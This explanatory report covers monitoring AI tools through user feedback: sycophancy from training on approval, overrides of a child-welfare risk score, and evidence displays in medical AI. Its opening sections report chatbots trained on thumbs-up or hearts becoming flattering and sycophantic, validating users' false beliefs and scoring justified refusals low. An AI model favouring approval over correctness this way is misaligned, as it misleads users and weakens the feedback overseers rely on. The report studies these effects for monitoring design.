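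OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns from expert testers block a release even when the quantitative results are good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but users can stay satisfied with wrong advice for a long time.

An experiment at Meta more cleanly isolates the effect of training a chatbot on user approval. Users of the company's chatbot can add a heart to an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward to train three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the predictions had.

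| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts from users | Scores for helpfulness and safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Both slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Helpfulness lower still, safety about the same as at 0.1 |

The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began adding endings like "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The prediction model also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, since users rarely give them a heart.

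If Meta had monitored the chatbot by counting hearts, the version with the most weight on hearts would have looked best. Across ten earlier versions that Meta hadn't trained on hearts, the prediction model's scores correlated closely (0.95) with the real changes in how many hearts users gave. But training on hearts weakened the connection between getting hearts and being helpful.

### Approval and correctness

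Approval is whether the user liked an output, and correctness is whether it was right by the reference standard. The two often match, because people dislike answers they know to be wrong. But users can approve of a wrong answer because it is pleasant, or disapprove of a right one because it is unwelcome.

Suppose that people put 1,000 beliefs to a chatbot, 700 true and 300 false, and rate every answer. They give a thumbs-up to 90% of answers that confirm a true belief, 80% of answers that confirm a false one and 40% of answers that correct a false one. A chatbot that is always right would get 750 thumbs-up. A chatbot that always agrees would be right only 700 times but would get 870. Training on these ratings would favour the second chatbot, and a dashboard that counted them would show its higher total as an improvement.

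These numbers are invented, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It shows that when raters have a certain kind of bias, a reward learned from their ratings favours agreement over correctness. Developers can also cause sycophancy without using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer also became more sycophantic.

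*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which the AI model Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that they received a larger share of thumbs-up than usual. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, but a thumbs-up given before sending wouldn't record that regret. Subject matter could explain part of the difference in ratings, since the risky conversations were more often about relationships than software, and people may rate the two differently.

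Training on user feedback can make that feedback less useful for monitoring, even when nobody wants flattery. In the earlier example, a system made 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, and users noticed 300 of them and reported 30. Suppose the developer retrains the system on those reports, which removes 250 of the errors that users could notice and none of the 200 that they couldn't. Errors fall by half, to 250, but users notice only 50 of them and, at the same reporting rate, report five instead of 30.

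The retraining was worthwhile, but reports have fallen by 83% while errors have fallen by 50%. Users now notice only 20% of the errors, down from 60%. If the system later makes more of the errors that users tend to miss, the number of reports will barely change. A developer who trains on feedback therefore needs other evidence for monitoring, such as a random sample of outputs that experts check and nobody uses for training.

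### What carries over to professional tools

Much of the advice about forms should work in a hospital. Doctors also need a visible button beside the output, categories in their own words and an optional comment box. Frik and colleagues suggest moving popular categories to the top of the list and rewording or removing rare ones. This makes the form quicker to use, but it can change which categories people choose, so a hospital that tracks the categories over time should record the date of every change to the list.

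Professionals usually know more about the output than consumers do. The eBay testers doubted that they could recognise a copyright violation, while a radiologist can often tell that the AI has mistaken a nipple shadow for a nodule. A professional's objection is therefore better evidence of an error, and the form can reasonably ask where the error is. The objection is still not proof, as the disagreements over mammograms in Singapore showed.

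A hospital also has better access to the right answer than a chatbot company does. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner may never find out if the advice was good, and the company has no reference standard to check it against. A hospital can ask another expert to read a scan, or wait for a later test. These checks cost money, but they give hospitals less reason to rely on users' approval.

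The stakes are higher in a hospital, for both patients and staff. If doctors, like the eBay testers, skip the thumbs buttons when a problem seems serious, they may report the worst errors to the help desk or the incident reporting system instead, and anyone monitoring the AI would need to read those reports too. Most eBay customers didn't mind being identified, but some radiologists fear that a recorded disagreement could be used against them, so eBay's experience doesn't justify leaving anonymity out of a hospital's form.

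Even a tool that answers only "clot" or "no clot" can learn to give answers that users approve of rather than correct ones. If radiologists at one hospital habitually dismiss very small clots, a tool retrained on their agreement will learn to stop flagging them. The agreement rate will rise while the tool misses more clots. Assistants that answer questions or draft notes are closer to ChatGPT, because a doctor may approve a well-written draft without noticing a mistake in it.

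## Unexplained overrides in child welfare screening

Child welfare staff often override risk scores without recording why. A second expert can't check a score the way they could re-read a radiology scan, because the score predicts what may happen to a child over the next two years. At one agency, however, researchers later learned which of the displayed scores had been miscalculated, so they could compare how staff responded to those scores and to correctly calculated ones.

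The Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool helps staff on the child protection hotline decide whether to investigate a report of possible child abuse or neglect.

### Who sees the score and who decides

A call screener takes the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records and clicks a button to generate the score. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the original version of the tool used more than 100 facts about each child, drawn from sources such as child protection, mental health and jail records. It estimated the probability that a judge would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the probability that somebody would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The tool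 converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the highest score for any child in the report. A later version, in use since late 2018, predicts only removal.

Screeners and their supervisors see the score as a red, yellow and green thermometer, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). The investigators who visit the family never see it. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center reports that families and their attorneys aren't allowed to know the score, so a parent can't point out that it is based on a mistaken record.

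The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, whatever the score. Staff have discretion over the rest. In the tool's first version, they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without investigation if any child's removal score was 18 or more. Lower scores came with no recommendation, so staff had nothing definite to override.

The county has since added defaults at both ends of the scale (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). For scores of 18 to 20, the software preselects an investigation if any child in the household is under 16. For scores of 1 to 12, it preselects no investigation if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do so.

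### When the displayed score was wrong

In the tool's first version, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones and found that most were identical or close. The researchers excluded reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

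A score is "wrong" here if the software miscalculated it. A correctly calculated score of 19 isn't wrong just because the child stays safely at home, since the tool only estimates a probability.

| Reports | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score the same or lower | About 30% |
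| All reports flagged as needing approval to close | 66% |
| Reports flagged only because of a miscalculated score | 57% |

Staff were therefore much more likely to investigate a family if the displayed score was too low than if it was right. The investigators' decisions suggest that staff judged well. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, but only 15% of the others. The investigators hadn't seen the scores, so the scores can't have influenced them directly. These figures don't cover the families whose reports staff closed.

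Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families the tool had flagged by mistake, though they might have investigated many of these anyway. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), an extended version of the study, adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. It found a slight automation bias when closing the report required approval, but concluded that staff usually overrode miscalculated scores appropriately.

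Staff may not have realised that the scores were wrong. They could still read the county's records and had heard the caller's account, so a screener who found several earlier reports about a family might have decided to investigate without giving the score much thought. Reports that should have been flagged were investigated about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Staff could therefore have noticed wrong scores far less often than they made the right decision.

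The recalculated scores are also an imperfect reference standard. Some differed from the displayed scores because the records had since changed, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the faulty queries. But if investigations led to some of the changes, that would partly explain why the recalculated scores agree with the screeners' decisions.

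### What the overrides could have revealed

A single override is weak evidence of a miscalculated score. Staff overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. If 100 of 1,000 flags were mistaken, staff would override 340 flags at these rates, including 43 of the mistaken ones. About one in eight overridden flags would therefore be mistaken, compared with one in ten of all flags.

Decisions to investigate despite a lower score are more informative. Suppose 1,000 reports have displayed scores of 11 to 15, and the score is too low for 100 of them. Staff would investigate about 60 of those 100 reports and 270 of the other 900. The score would be too low in about 18% of the investigated reports, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

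The fault would also have raised the overall investigation rate in this group from 30% to 33%. A county that charted the rate might notice the rise after a few thousand reports, but only if it knew what the rate would have been without the fault.

Even a visible rise wouldn't have shown its cause. Staff might investigate more low-scoring families because a child's death was in the news, because a new supervisor was more cautious, or because callers were reporting more serious problems. A log of only scores and decisions would look much the same in each case. A comment such as "this looks low for a family with four earlier reports" would have suggested that the tool was missing the family's history, much as override comments in hospitals revealed a drug missing from an alert.

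Screeners couldn't have reported the zeros, because the tool displayed only the score, not the values used to calculate it. A technician would have had to trace the problem from their comments. Recalculating a sample of scores from the stored records every day would probably have caught this fault sooner, without feedback from staff. Comments are more useful for problems that nobody has thought to test for.

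### What screeners knew and whom they could tell

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed the county's hotline staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they found that screeners used details of the allegation to infer what was probably happening in the family, then decided whether to rely on the score. A caller might explain that a relative who used to look after the child had just moved away. The tool can't account for the move if it isn't in the county's records.

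The screeners knew much less about the tool. They didn't know which data it used or how much each item counted, and some reran it with slightly different information to see how the score changed. This was a sensible experiment, but it also shows how hard it would have been for them to tell a fault from an ordinary result they didn't understand.

Staff had several ways to raise concerns. The department's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) describes plans for analysts to support screeners on site and interview them informally during the tool's early weeks. By April 2019, the tool also had a function for reporting scores that seemed wrong or surprising. This function was better than an override log for finding faults, because screeners could question a score even when it didn't affect their decision.

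Some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt the county discounted their feedback. Some also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. The county's official policy was that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement, but an older version of its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that reports with the highest scores "must be investigated". A lack of overrides may therefore mean that staff agreed with the tool, or that they didn't think it was worth arguing.

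Staff turnover could also make overrides less informative. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that screeners coped with the fault partly because they had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had worked without them. If newer staff now make most decisions, the same fault might lead to fewer overrides. The county could mistake that drop for an improvement in the tool, as with radiologists' falling rejection rates.

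The fault and the interviews are no longer recent. According to the county's current page, the tool is still in use, but the formal evaluations listed there date from 2018 and 2019. The county has also published an overview of a later evaluation by Stanford researchers. The most recent evidence on why staff depart from such scores comes from a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions there. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with the tool, they said that it lacked context and put too much weight on past events and certain risk factors. These discussions are a useful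 source of feedback because caseworkers explain their reasoning without having to fill in a form. Their explanations may still be incomplete, since people can reach a decision on other grounds and justify it afterwards.

### Four meanings of an override

An override may mean that the score is wrong, but the worker may also have other information, have a different goal or be biased.

The Allegheny tool predicts long-term risk, while screeners also have to consider whether a child is safe now. A low score can therefore be correct even when a child needs help immediately. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), staff weren't sure how to combine long-term risk with immediate safety.

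The county already had some data that could help explain these overrides. In an early study that the county summarises, screeners rated each report from 1 to 3 for risk and for the severity of the threat to the child's safety. Their decisions matched these ratings more closely than they matched the tool's score. If a screener rates the threat as severe and then investigates a report that the tool scored low, the override may well reflect concern about immediate safety.

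A record of only whether staff investigated can also hide partial agreement. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child welfare algorithm, lists other options workers had, including opening a prevention case, notifying the police and choosing a low-risk or high-risk investigation. For example, a worker who closes a high-scoring report but opens a prevention case has still acted on the risk.

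Bias is harder to identify, because an override can reduce unfairness or add to it. Fogliato and colleagues found that racial disparities were smaller when staff used the tool than they would have been if the county had followed the tool alone, which suggests that overrides reduced disparities. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that the tool also reduced disparities, compared with staff working without it. Both findings can be true if staff and the tool each correct some of the other's bias.

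The studies do disagree about whether disparities changed after the county introduced the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change. Their data end in 2017, while Rittenhouse and colleagues also used later data, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, a smaller gap between groups doesn't show that staff made the right decision about any particular family.

### One case, four explanations

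Suppose a school nurse reports that a nine-year-old girl often arrives hungry and spends some nights alone. She is the only child in the household. The tool gives a score of 8 and preselects "no investigation", but the screener decides to investigate and the supervisor agrees. The log records only the score and the override. The table shows how a short list of reasons could help explain the override.

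| What happened | Reason the screener might choose | How the county could check |
|---|---|---|
| The family has four earlier reports, but the tool counted none | "The score seems to miss or misread the records" | Recalculate the score from the stored records |
| The nurse said that the girl's grandmother, who used to look after her, died last week | "I have information that the tool doesn't use" | Confirm the information and see whether the records include it |
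| The screener accepts that removal is unlikely, but thinks the girl is unsafe tonight | "The long-term risk may be low, but the child needs help now" | Compare the screener's safety rating with what the investigator finds |
| The screener would have closed the same report about a family in a richer neighbourhood | Probably one of the two reasons above | Have a second screener judge the report without the family's name, race or address |

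Only the first explanation is evidence of a scoring fault, and several similar responses in a week would justify an urgent technical check. If many screeners choose the second, the county might consider adding a data source, though callers will always know some facts before they are entered in a database. The third suggests that the tool should explain more clearly what it predicts, or display immediate safety separately.

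The list can't identify bias directly, because few people would select "I was biased" and most who are biased don't know it. To detect it, the county would have to compare decisions across many reports with similar allegations and ask second screeners to review some of them. More than one explanation can also apply to the same override. The nurse might mention the grandmother's death in a case where the tool has also missed four reports, so screeners should be able to choose several reasons and add a comment.

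Choosing a reason would take little time compared with the 30 to 60 minutes that staff typically spend on a report. Asking for one only after overrides would give staff another incentive to agree with the tool, so the county could ask after every override and a random tenth of agreements. The answers would probably show that some screeners who agreed with the score had doubts about it but decided not to act on them.

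The county also plans to tell screeners when their overrides may have improved or weakened the tool's performance. It would first need to know the reason for each override. Otherwise, it might tell a screener that investigating the girl's family was a mistake because she was never removed from home, when the screener had only wanted to make sure she was safe that night.

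## Showing the evidence behind an output

Screeners in Allegheny County couldn't report that their tool had missed a family's history, because they saw the score but none of the values used to calculate it. An evidence display is the part of the screen that shows what an output is based on, such as a marked area of an X-ray or the blood test that triggered an alert. It can help users notice errors and identify in their feedback which piece of evidence was wrong.

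A display can help users spot errors without letting them give feedback on the evidence, or the reverse. If the screeners had seen "earlier reports: 0" beside the score, some would probably have spotted the mistake, but they would still have needed a way to respond to that line. The radiologists in Thailand wanted to mark where on an X-ray the AI had gone wrong. Such marks would help the developer, but only with errors the radiologists had already noticed.

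### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the user sees | An error it could expose | What the user could mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Colour over the parts of an image that most influenced the output | The AI reacted to a heart monitor lead | The coloured area |
| Source passage | The sentence in a patient's record that an answer relies on | The answer misreports an operation | The passage, as misread or irrelevant |
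| Key input values | The measurements that raised a score most, ideally with their times | A value is missing, mistyped or old | The value |
| Comparable cases | Images or patients with a known diagnosis | The current patient looks nothing like them | The case that doesn't match |

A heatmap shows where the software found something, but not how the software interpreted it. Colour over a real shadow in the lung may look reassuring even if the software has mistaken a scar for a tumour. Similar cases provide more information about the diagnosis, but the user has to compare them with the current patient. Source passages and input values are easier to check, because the user can usually tell from the patient's record whether the software quoted a letter correctly or used the latest test.

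All four work poorly for omissions. If the software misses a clot, it may have nothing on the scan to highlight, and a summary that leaves out an allergy won't link to the passage that mentions it.

Developers can also have a language model explain an output in prose, but the explanation may be only a plausible case for an answer that different software produced. If a doctor marks "the border is irregular" as false, the developer learns that the sentence is wrong, but not whether the diagnostic software relied on the border. A doctor's objection that a blood test is too old is more useful, provided the software used that test.

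### Typical images of the predicted diagnosis

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested 2-factor retrieval (2FR). When the AI predicts a diagnosis for a chest X-ray, 2FR also shows four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. If the AI wrongly predicts a collapsed lung, comparing the patient's X-ray with four confirmed collapsed lungs should make the difference easier to see.

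The experiment involved 69 physicians in the United States and Canada. Twenty-five were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal medicine, anaesthesia, emergency medicine or surgery. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options. They received four kinds of help, each on three of the X-rays. The researchers selected the X-rays so that the AI was right on only eight of the 12.

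| Help | Physicians' accuracy where the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy where the AI was wrong | Average over all 12 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis with an optional heatmap | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| AI diagnosis with four typical images (2FR) | 69% | 27% | 55% |

2FR has the best figure in the last column, which is calculated from the other two, but its whole advantage over the bare diagnosis comes from X-rays on which the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, physicians did equally well with and without the typical images. The 70% that the paper reports as 2FR's "overall accuracy" is the rounded figure for only the cases the AI got right.

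The gain from 64% to 69% could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 51% to 76% and from 57% to 81%. The study also doesn't rule out some benefit on wrong diagnoses. It collected only about 69 answers with each kind of help on X-rays that the AI got wrong, and the interval for 2FR on those X-rays runs from 12% to 43%. The subgroups are even smaller. When the AI was right, radiologists scored about 65% with 2FR and 60% with the diagnosis alone, a difference of two or three answers.

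These figures measure how often physicians diagnosed correctly, not how often they noticed the AI's error. A physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but chose another wrong one counts as incorrect, just like one who accepted it, so the noticing rate could be well above 27%. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to compare how often physicians chose the AI's wrong diagnosis when given each kind of help with how often they would have chosen it unaided.

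The physicians also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and their ratings barely changed when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence that the typical images didn't raise much doubt, although a physician who recognizes that a diagnosis is wrong may feel confident too.

Typical images of the predicted diagnosis also leave the doctor to remember what the alternatives look like. Adding examples of the second most likely diagnosis might help, but the experiment didn't test this.

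### When the explanation makes an error convincing

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 images, both with and without the AI, which was right on ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the AI's answer and confidence either alone or with one of three kinds of evidence: a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

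| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped people most on average, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. This harm is hard to see in the average because the AI was usually right. Compared with showing the answer alone, the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the answer alone would be better if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

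A team that relies on users to report errors would have trouble much sooner. With a written explanation, people accept more of the AI's errors, so they have fewer to report. A company that chose its display by average accuracy would have picked the one that hid the most errors. (The size of the extra harm is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it was 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.)

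The explanations rarely described features that weren't there. More often, they applied genuine medical criteria to features that only partly met them. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and a person without medical training couldn't tell that it was misleading here. MIT IMES's news article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

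Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was wrong on two or three of the photographs, but its wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors by relying on their training.

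This may be partly true, but accuracy could not have fallen much, because the physicians' first diagnosis, made without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has been misled, but their accuracy doesn't fall. There is better evidence that expertise helps: 320 medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But this doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the physicians noticed.

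With the written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI), though they weren't right more often than with the AI's answer alone. A hospital could use this for feedback by asking physicians to rate their confidence and sending cases where they agreed with the AI but had low confidence to a second expert, who might find errors that nobody had objected to.

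The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. When the AI's answer came first, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points in the group with written explanations. Each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians, so the rise amounts to three or four people. The advice is still sensible for monitoring, because it gives the hospital a diagnosis that the AI hasn't influenced.

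### What other medical experiments found

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians or other decision-makers. Thirteen measured whether explanations changed performance. Performance improved in five, stayed about the same in six and got worse in two.

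In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their sense of understanding it, which might lead them to reject the advice. Two of the first three studies are also among the five that found better overall performance, so a display can improve overall performance while making errors harder to notice.

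Counting studies gives small and large experiments the same weight, and these 45 studies differed in their tasks and explanations. Only two took place in real clinical work, and 12 used simulated AI advice. Only one followed clinicians over time, though after a few weeks they might learn to recognize a poor explanation or stop reading it.

Explanations can also fail to reveal a systematic fault. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The figure combines the effects of the biased answers and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations did harm.

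### Evidence that users can check

Explanations may work better when users can test them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones.

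So the explanations helped whether the answer was right or wrong, unlike the written explanations for skin images. One likely reason is that a reader can check an argument against the text of the question, while most people can't judge whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. This fits a survey by Fok and Weld, cited by Solomon and colleagues, which found that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either alone unless they help the person verify the answer.

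But this can't be the whole reason, because participants who saw expert-written explanations for the same questions corrected fewer of the wrong answers (36.2%). Even with the best display, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Asking users which display they like is a poor way to choose one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), online participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given level. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists.

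This complicates feedback, because an ingredient list is easier to correct than a set of similar plates. In one example, the AI had mistaken apples and beets for avocados and bacon. A user who noticed could mark "bacon" as wrong, and the developer would know what to fix. With four similar plates, the user might be more likely to notice the error but would have no single mistake to mark. A designer might need to show both, but no experiment here tested the combination.

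**Source links.** A link to a source lets a user check an answer, but it can also reassure a user who never opens it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers less when they checked the citations, though people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check.

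*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a more practical test, a pilot in which summaries for heart failure patients linked key details to the original documents. Physicians who relied on the summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. That is a good reason to use such summaries, but the pilot's overall accuracy doesn't show whether the links helped anyone catch a false statement.

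A hospital could test whether source links help physicians catch errors by putting known errors into some test summaries and comparing physicians who have the links with physicians who don't. In everyday use, it could also record which links people open. If a physician approves a summary without opening any sources, the approval is weak evidence that the summary's details are right.

### More than accepting or rejecting

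Clinicians often use only part of what an AI tells them. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that many studies miss this because they only let participants accept or reject the AI's output. Intensive care clinicians, for example, may follow some parts of a treatment recommendation and ignore others, depending on how urgent the case is.

Researchers can also misjudge an AI's effect if they test it apart from the rest of a clinician's work. A wrong AI diagnosis might mislead a doctor in an experiment, but on a ward it could prompt a test or an early follow-up that reveals the real problem. Clinicians have also used explanations to communicate with patients or justify decisions to colleagues, so a heatmap that doesn't help them catch errors could still be worth keeping.

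*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper and doesn't estimate how often any of this happens. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of acceptance, but they want more realistic experiments in which, for example, radiologists write their diagnoses in their own words. The primary care physicians in the skin study did type their diagnoses, but they saw only a photograph and couldn't examine the patient or ask about symptoms.

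Recording whether a user accepted an output is useful when the output is as simple as "clot" or "no clot", but it is less informative for complex recommendations. Suppose an AI recommends fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure, and the doctor gives only the fluids. Logging this as an override would count the fluids as a mistake, while logging it as an acceptance would hide the doctor's objection to the drug. Recording a separate response to each part would avoid both problems.

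A doctor may agree with a diagnosis but think that the AI reached it from the wrong part of the scan. If the only choices were "agree" and "disagree", the doctor would probably agree, and the developer wouldn't learn that the AI had been right by luck.

### A radiotherapy prototype

*Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection of differences* (Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues, 2025) presents a radiotherapy prototype that lets users inspect evidence and then correct the AI. Cancer patients receive radiotherapy over a series of sessions. At each session, a detector measures the radiation, and software maps how the measurement differs from what the treatment plan predicts. The AI then classifies the likely cause, such as a shrunken tumour. In earlier tests on synthetic data, it identified ten types of error with 86.6% accuracy.

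The main users would be medical physicists, who check that patients receive the planned dose. They would use the prototype as follows:

1. A list shows each patient's session, whether it passed, and how certain the AI is.
2. The physicist opens a session and sees the images most relevant to the error that the AI has identified. For a shrunken tumour, these are the planning scan and a scan from the session.
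3. A physicist who doubts the AI can ask for a heatmap of the areas that most influenced it. The designers kept the heatmap hidden until then to avoid overloading people.
4. The physicist accepts the error type or corrects it. The software stores corrections in a database, which developers would use to retrain the AI regularly.

The correction is much more informative than a click on "wrong". If physicists repeatedly change "tumour shrinkage" to "patient in the wrong position", the developer knows which two errors the AI confuses. But the physicists correct only the conclusion. The description of the prototype doesn't include a way to mark part of the heatmap as irrelevant, so the developer would have to work out what led the AI to the wrong conclusion.

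The design could also collect a lopsided set of corrections. The four users who tried it said they would accept a session without further investigation if the AI found no error and was highly certain, for example 99%. Users would therefore give no feedback on the errors the AI missed with the most confidence. All four noticed a session that had passed with low certainty, even though it was at the bottom of the list, and said they would investigate it. In that case, a simple certainty score may have directed their attention better than a heatmap would have.

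Users found the heatmap hard to interpret. It covered a map of radiation differences that even physicists find difficult to read. The users suggested showing the patient's anatomy and the dose in three dimensions instead. They also wanted to know how the AI calculated its certainty, so they could tell how low a score had to be before they should investigate.

A team of eight designed the prototype, a clickable mock-up with simulated images, in five days. Three physicists and one quality assurance expert tested it. They rated it 6 or 7 out of 7 for usefulness but 4 to 6 for trustworthiness, partly because they had no experience of using it. The equipment maker Varian funded the wider project and employed four of the authors.

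This design study doesn't show that the prototype would improve monitoring. Nobody used it to check real treatments, and the researchers didn't measure whether the heatmap helped users find errors or whether users' corrections were right. The AI was wrong in one test case, but its relatively low certainty gave users a hint. A better test would include confident errors and compare physicists with and without the heatmap. Before retraining on the corrections, the developer should have a second expert check some of them, since physicists can be wrong too.

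### One value out of date

Input values give users something more definite to correct. Suppose a sepsis alert appears at 14:10 for a patient on a surgical ward. It lists the three values that raised the patient's risk score most:

| Value | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 118 beats a minute | 14:02 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 13:50 |
| Lactate | 3.8 mmol/L | 05:15 |

Lactate can build up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and a high level is a warning sign in sepsis. But the nurse knows a test at 11:30 gave a normal result of 1.3. She clicks the lactate value and chooses "out of date". The software stores her response with the alert, the value and its time.

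If the screen had offered only a "wrong" button, the monitoring team would know much less.

| What the team wants to know | From a "wrong" click | From the mark on lactate |
|---|---|---|
| What did the nurse object to? | Unknown | The lactate result from 05:15 |
| What should the team check first? | The patient's whole record, perhaps after calling the nurse | Whether the 11:30 result had reached the hospital's database by 14:10, and why the tool didn't use it |
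| Was the alert wrong? | The nurse apparently thought so | Unknown until the team recalculates the score |
| Can the team look for the same fault elsewhere? | Only after finding the cause | Yes, by searching for alerts based on an old result when a newer one existed |

A "wrong" click records the nurse's opinion of the alert itself, which a marked value does not. An alert can be right even if one of its inputs is old, because the patient's heart rate and temperature might still justify it. The screen should therefore let the nurse mark a value and, separately, give an opinion of the alert.

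The mark's biggest advantage is that it can lead the team to errors nobody reported. Suppose the team searches a month's 2,000 alerts and finds 160 that used an old lactate result when a newer one was available. Nurses had marked only 12 of these. The team recalculates all 160 scores with the newer results, and 100 of the alerts disappear. The fault had therefore caused 5% of the month's alerts, which the team could not have learned from the 12 marks alone.

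The team can run the same search on patients who had no alert. If the tool used an old, normal lactate result instead of a newer, high one, it may have failed to warn anyone. No nurse could have marked the old value, because no alert appeared.

This works only if the fault leaves a trace in the stored data. If the patient's heart was beating fast because he had just climbed the stairs, a search of the database probably won't find similar cases. "Out of date" is also ambiguous, since the nurse might choose it when no newer test exists and she simply wants one. A short list of reasons would separate these problems:

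- A newer value exists.
- Someone measured or entered the value wrongly.
- The value is too old to rely on, and the patient needs a new test.
- The value is right, but something else explains it.

The tool may also have used dozens of values that aren't on the screen. If the fault is in one of those, the nurse can't mark it, so she needs an option such as "important information is missing" and room for a comment.

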